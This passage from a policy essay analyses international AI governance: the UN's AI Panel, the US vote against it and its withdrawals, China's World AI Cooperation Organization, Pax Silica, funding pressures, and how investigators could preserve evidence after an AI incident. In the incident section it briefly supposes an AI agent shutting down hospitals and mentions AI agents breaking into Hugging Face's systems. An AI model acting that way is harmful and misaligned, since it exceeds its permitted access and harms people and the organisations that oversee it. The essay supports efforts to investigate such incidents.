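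Published methods and laboratory safeguards did not change any accused government's position. Assad's government called the team's findings fabricated, and Russia and China still reject the findings that concern them. Even Malaysia's prime minister, whose country's police had helped collect the evidence against Russia over MH17, dismissed it as hearsay in 2019. Good methods are still worthwhile because an inquiry needs the support of undecided states.

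### An AI incident with the evidence in one company

Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospitals in several countries, and the only full record of what it did is on its developer's servers in the United States or China. Like WHO's advisory group, the investigators could know a great deal about the damage and still be unable to tell what caused it.

They would have one advantage: AI systems often leave traces outside the company that developed them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion. Hospitals, cloud providers and network operators could also give investigators copies of their logs without asking the developer. In the MH17 case, evidence from outside the responsible party was enough to identify the weapon and its owner. Such evidence would be less useful for showing whether the developer's managers had ignored a warning.

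A neutral body that held a copy of the preserved logs and model could publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The chain of custody would then start within days, compared with six months for the Kafr Zeita cylinder. The fingerprints could not show that the logs were complete when the developer handed them over, so investigators would also have to compare the logs with the victims' records.

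The OPCW's use of control samples would also work well in AI investigations. Two laboratories in different countries could each test the preserved model alongside other models, some known to misbehave in the same way and some known not to, without being told which was which. A laboratory that skewed its results to clear or convict the developer would risk misjudging a control. Agents do not always act the same way twice, so the laboratories would need to run each test many times.

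The company should supply evidence and comment on the draft, but its staff should not write the findings. If they did, outsiders could not tell whether a finding was the investigators' judgement or a compromise with the company. The same problem arose in 2021 with the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin. Officials from the company's home country should follow the same rule. Investigators from the countries that suffered most also have an interest in the outcome, so they should not lead the inquiry alone.

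The findings should also separate what an AI agent did from who is to blame for it. The OPCW's team could identify a helicopter's unit without knowing who gave the order. AI investigators might be sure that a company's agent caused the damage but unsure whether the company had been careless. They would have little reason to accuse the company's government unless officials had directed the agent or concealed evidence. A court or a board of states could decide liability later.

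States should agree on the mandate before an incident, when nobody knows whose company will be the first suspect. It should cover every country and continue until a majority votes to end it. If the mandate needed yearly renewal, any state with a veto could end the inquiry just before an unwelcome report.

None of this would force a company to open its servers. The OPCW's team had no power to compel anyone, and an AI inquiry would depend on the developer's home government to order the company to cooperate. If that government refused, the investigators should publish a list of the items they had asked for and, for each one, the explanations they could not rule out without it. They should not treat the refusal as proof of guilt, because a company may be protecting trade secrets or details that would help criminals. But the list would make it harder for the government to claim that the inquiry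 had cleared its company.

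## Refusal, withdrawal and rival bodies: what happens when a major power stays out

Investigators of an AI incident would need help from the developer's home government, which for many leading models is the United States. The US government does not think the UN should govern AI at all. China supports the UN's bodies but has also founded an AI organisation of its own.

### The vote on the Panel's members

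On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, in a vote requested by the United States. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, raised concerns about overreach, opaque selection and the possible influence of authoritarian governments. She also objected on grounds of sovereignty, saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said the United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

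The Panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a rule, so the charge of overreach exaggerates its current powers. The charge is more reasonable as a forecast. Nine months after the vote, Guterres asked states for a framework with independent oversight, and the 2027 review could lead to talks on a treaty, so a government that wants neither has good reason to object early.

Greater openness could answer the complaint about selection, but no reform of the Panel could remove the worry about authoritarian influence, because a body that includes every state will give authoritarian states some influence. Lovelace was concerned about what might happen, and neither the Associated Press nor the United Nations reports her giving an example of such influence on the Panel.

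The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, though it could easily have asked for one. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

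Adoption without a vote shows only that nobody objected strongly enough to ask for one. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China that day, said the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its core priorities. Support for the agreement was therefore weaker than it looked on more than one side, and the American position has since hardened. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

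### What the United States has left

Five weeks before the vote, Trump had ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these bodies no longer served American interests. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the UN's climate convention. For UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops participating in or funding them, as far as US law permits.

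*Opting Out*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the order mainly affected smaller agencies and niche coalitions. That is true of the cotton committee and the lead and zinc study group, but hardly of the climate convention. The list does not include the IAEA, ICAO, the ITU or the OPCW. The United States left the WHO separately in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on 31 December.

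American officials still attend meetings on AI that cannot bind them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth at the first Dialogue in Geneva. On 26 September the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* in The Business Times.

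The bilateral dialogue may worry small states more than American absence from Geneva would. If it works, it could reduce the risk of an accident or conflict that would hurt everyone. But the two countries could also settle questions about testing or access to models and present the result to the other 191 UN members, who would have no vote on it.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement to set it up, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brazil, Cuba and Serbia were also founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

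Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Dominica, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. The Business Times noted that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories.

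The Chinese organisation's design helps explain its appeal to developing countries. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI law scored −2. No other established organisation combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda built around development.

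These scores measure what institutions profess, not what they do. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their coding and acknowledged that, as of June, the organisation had no charter, secretariat, budget or voting rules. It now has a founding agreement, but the foreign ministry's summary does not explain who will pay or how members will vote. Until that is clear, nobody can tell whether a small member such as Dominica will have any real say in the organisation's decisions.

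Guey and colleagues describe the organisation as an example of competitive regime creation, the political science term for building a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. China presents it as compatible with the UN. The agreement invokes the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported.

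WAICO is probably more of a rival to American influence than to the Panel, since it has not announced a scientific assessment. It could still draw support away from the UN. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. A minister with a small travel budget may well choose Shanghai if it offers training and Geneva offers a report and a two-day meeting.

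### Pax Silica and the Paris Call

The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. At the coalition's second summit, in June 2026, the American official Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework and offered "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that countries should aim to contribute to the next breakthrough rather than build every part of the technology at home. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories to Pax Silica after the summit. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

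Fewer governments have signed France's Paris Call, which commits its signers to some independent testing and to sharing warnings. BetaKit reported that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, though they still can.

Several governments took part in the launch without signing. The British and Japanese prime ministers attended, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dialled in, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. China is absent from the new text, but it has not refused every agreement made in Paris. In February 2025 it signed a much vaguer summit statement there that the United States and Britain refused to sign, as TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reported.

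| | States taking part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel and the Dialogue | All 193 UN members may attend the Dialogue | Voted against the Panel, spoke at the Dialogue | Supports both |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | Founder | Not a member |
| Paris Call | 6 | Attended the launch but did not sign | Did not sign |

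Smaller countries do not treat these groups as exclusive. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's agreement three weeks later. Costa Rica, which had helped lead the talks on the Panel, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica shortly before that Dialogue opened. This is sensible because a country that needs American chips and Chinese training has little to gain by choosing between them.

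The danger for the UN is that these countries will keep attending its meetings but take their serious business elsewhere. Oweke expects that if the Dialogue fails, exclusive clubs and incompatible national policies will take its place. The clubs already exist, so the Dialogue has to offer something they do not, most obviously a place where members of both groups can question each other's claims in front of everyone else.

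### Money as leverage

A government can also weaken an institution by not paying for it. UN bodies get their money mainly from assessed contributions, which members must pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, and voluntary contributions, which donors can reserve for particular projects or stop at any time.

Dues are more reliable than gifts, but the UN cannot force anyone to pay them. The only automatic penalty is that a state loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as two years' dues. On the day it appointed the Panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and China for 20%, so either can cause a crisis by paying late, long before it loses its vote. At the end of 2025, members owed the regular budget about $1.6 billion,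 a record, and most of that was owed by the United States.

Because the Panel depends on existing UN resources and gifts, it competes with the rest of the UN whenever the budget shrinks. It also borrows staff from other agencies. UNESCO, which supplies some of the rapporteurs, is about to lose American dues, and the United Nations University, which supplies the drafting staff, is on Trump's list of 66 organizations. The university is funded by its endowment and voluntary gifts, so the order may not affect the Panel, but a large contributor can put pressure on the Panel without mentioning it.

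The United States has left UNESCO before. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine, and US law then required Washington to stop paying its dues, about $80 million a year and 22% of the total. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. Over the following decade it found other donors, and by 2025 the United States provided only about 8% of its whole budget, including gifts. When the US government announced that year that it would leave again, UNESCO could reasonably say it was prepared.

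The WHO was less prepared for the United States to leave. In 2022–23 the United States gave it about $1.28 billion, more than any other government, but only about a sixth of this was dues. After Washington announced its exit in 2025, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and began reducing its staff by nearly a quarter. Its remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years.

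China's pledge helped the WHO, but it also shows why replacing a lost donor can create a new impartiality problem. If the Panel lost its German or Japanese money and one other government offered to cover the whole gap, that government's rivals would have reason to worry. The Panel costs little because its members are unpaid and it has a staff of about 20, so it could afford to cap each donor at perhaps a fifth of its income. An oversight body with inspectors and laboratories would cost far more and would need dues from the start.

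### Can a body work without the leading developer?

An AI body without the United States may still be able to get the facts it needs, because companies and universities hold most of them. Two of the Panel's members are American, several more work in the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although their government did not. Many people would also argue that such a body lacks the power to change anything, and access to facts doesn't resolve that objection.

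In February 2025 the US government kept its officials away from the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou and ended support for the staff of one of its working groups. But observer organisations can also nominate authors, and a group of American universities nominated US scientists for the next reports this way. The IPCC lost money and official expertise, but it could still use American climate science, most of which is published in journals.

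AI differs from climate science because much of the important evidence is unpublished, and a government can keep it that way. Tanner and colleagues describe a voluntary American scheme, created in June 2026, under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but the Panel has no equivalent. The same month, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company said it had to restrict foreign nationals' access, according to Financial Express. If the government imposed such controls during an investigation, even a willing company could not help a foreign expert.

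The International Seabed Authority is a better comparison for judging whether a major power can change an institution by staying out. It regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, under a 1982 treaty that treats the minerals there as the common heritage of mankind. The US government refused to sign the treaty. It objected to limits on production, to rules that could force mining companies to share their technology with developing countries, and to a decision-making system that did not guarantee it influence.

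By 1994 the treaty was about to take effect with almost no industrial members, so the other states rewrote the mining rules in a second agreement. They dropped the production limits and the forced sharing of technology, and reserved a seat on the authority's 36-member Council for the country that had the world's largest economy when the treaty took effect. That country was the United States, and it keeps its claim to the seat even if China's economy becomes larger. The seat is in a group of four major consumers of minerals, any three of which can block a decision.

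President Bill Clinton's government signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it, and over thirty years later the American seat is still empty. In April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one through its US subsidiary. The authority objected, but it cannot stop a company that works under an American permit.

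The concessions partly succeeded, since Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within a few years of the rewrite. The authority has since issued about 30 exploration contracts, including several to China and companies China sponsors, and it can set rules for most of the world's would-be miners. But if the country that stays out has the money and technology to mine alone, the members' restraint may leave more for it to mine.

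An AI overseer without the United States would be in a similar position. It could set conditions for models that its members buy, and American companies might comply if the market were large enough, but it could not inspect a data centre in Texas. The Panel needs much less from the US government, since it can publish its report without US approval.

### Do holdouts come round?

Supporters of universal bodies are more hopeful, arguing that if nearly every country takes part, the few that stay out will eventually have to accept the result. Oweke explains that many developing countries see the UN as the only platform where everyone can shape the rules. These countries hope to avoid depending on technology and standards that others designed without them.

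China and France stayed out of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for more than two decades before joining in 1992. The treaty recognised both as nuclear powers and let them keep their weapons, so joining required few concessions. India, Israel and Pakistan would have had to give up the option of a bomb, and they never joined.

UNESCO provides a closer parallel. In 2021, when the United States was not a member, UNESCO's members adopted principles on the ethics of AI. In 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told senators that China had become UNESCO's largest contributor and that the organisation was working on rules for AI. "We want to be there," he said. The United States rejoined that July, despite opposition from China, Russia and others.

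The Americans returned to UNESCO because they feared that a rival was gaining influence in a body that mattered. UNESCO's wide membership helped to make it matter, but was not enough by itself. Two years after the return, a new president announced another exit, so a holdout's decision to join may last only as long as the government that made it.

Other countries designed the IPCC from the start to suit a major power, the United States. Shardul Agrawala traced its creation in *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998). In the mid-1980s a small group of independent scientists was already advising on greenhouse gases, and Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, was pressing for a treaty. Within the US government, the environmental agency favoured action, while the energy department distrusted an assessment by scientists who did not answer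 to governments. The compromise was an intergovernmental panel, which gave officials a role in the science and postponed a decision on the treaty.

This design worked very well at keeping the United States involved. The country helped to lead the IPCC's early work, ratified the climate convention in 1992, and stayed in the IPCC for 37 years, including under presidents who disliked the findings. But the design also gave every other government a say over the summaries, which Saudi Arabia and others later used to resist wording they disliked, and it did not stop the United States from leaving in 2026.

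Developing countries were uneasy about the IPCC from early on because rich countries supplied most of its scientists and officials. The features that made it acceptable to Washington did not convince poorer countries that it was a fair place to negotiate a climate treaty. Partly for this reason, the General Assembly put the treaty negotiations under its own authority in December 1990 instead of leaving them to the IPCC and its parent agencies.

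### What concessions would cost small states

Small states have reasons to want the United States inside an AI body. If it stays out, they may have to choose between American and Chinese rules, and neither government will need their votes. But if it joins, they could also lose the chance to build, test and use AI on their own terms. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said at the end of the Bridgetown summit that every country should have that chance, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give it to countries without data centres.

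Some of what Lovelace asked for would not harm these states. If the UN explained how it chose the Panel's members, Barbados would learn as much as the United States. If the UN also promised that the Panel would never issue binding rules, small states would lose little that they have now, although some of them would like the Panel to become stronger.

Cutting the UN's capacity-building work would be a much larger concession. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank it first in the consultations before the first Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. The G77 and China accepted a weak resolution in 2025 partly because it still included development, and they would probably see removing development as breaking the bargain.

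Excluding experts or governments that Washington considers authoritarian would do even more harm. China would presumably leave, and other members of its new organisation might too. The UN would then be running another club of like-minded countries, and the United States already has one in Pax Silica.

A reserved seat on an oversight board is easier to defend than a veto, since the IAEA gives seats to countries with advanced technology and small states still take part. If the United States and China could each stop an inspection of their own companies, a small state that suffered an AI accident would have no better chance of learning the cause than it has today. By joining, it would also have endorsed a body that appeared to be investigating. Stone's theory implies that weaker members may tolerate some informal control by a powerful state, but a veto would give formal control to two rival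 states.

The seabed negotiators made their concessions before the United States had ratified anything, and could not take them back. The founders of an AI overseer could instead offer a country a reserved seat that takes effect only once the country has joined and paid its dues, and lapses if the country leaves. The offer could expire after a set period, such as five years, so that the other members do not spend decades keeping rules they accepted only for the benefit of a country that never joined.

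A small state that urgently needs chips might give up a procedural right in return for a data centre. That can be a rational choice, but every other small state would lose the right too, including those that received nothing. Small states would do better to negotiate as a group and ask for access to computing power as part of the deal than to let the United States or China make each of them a separate offer.
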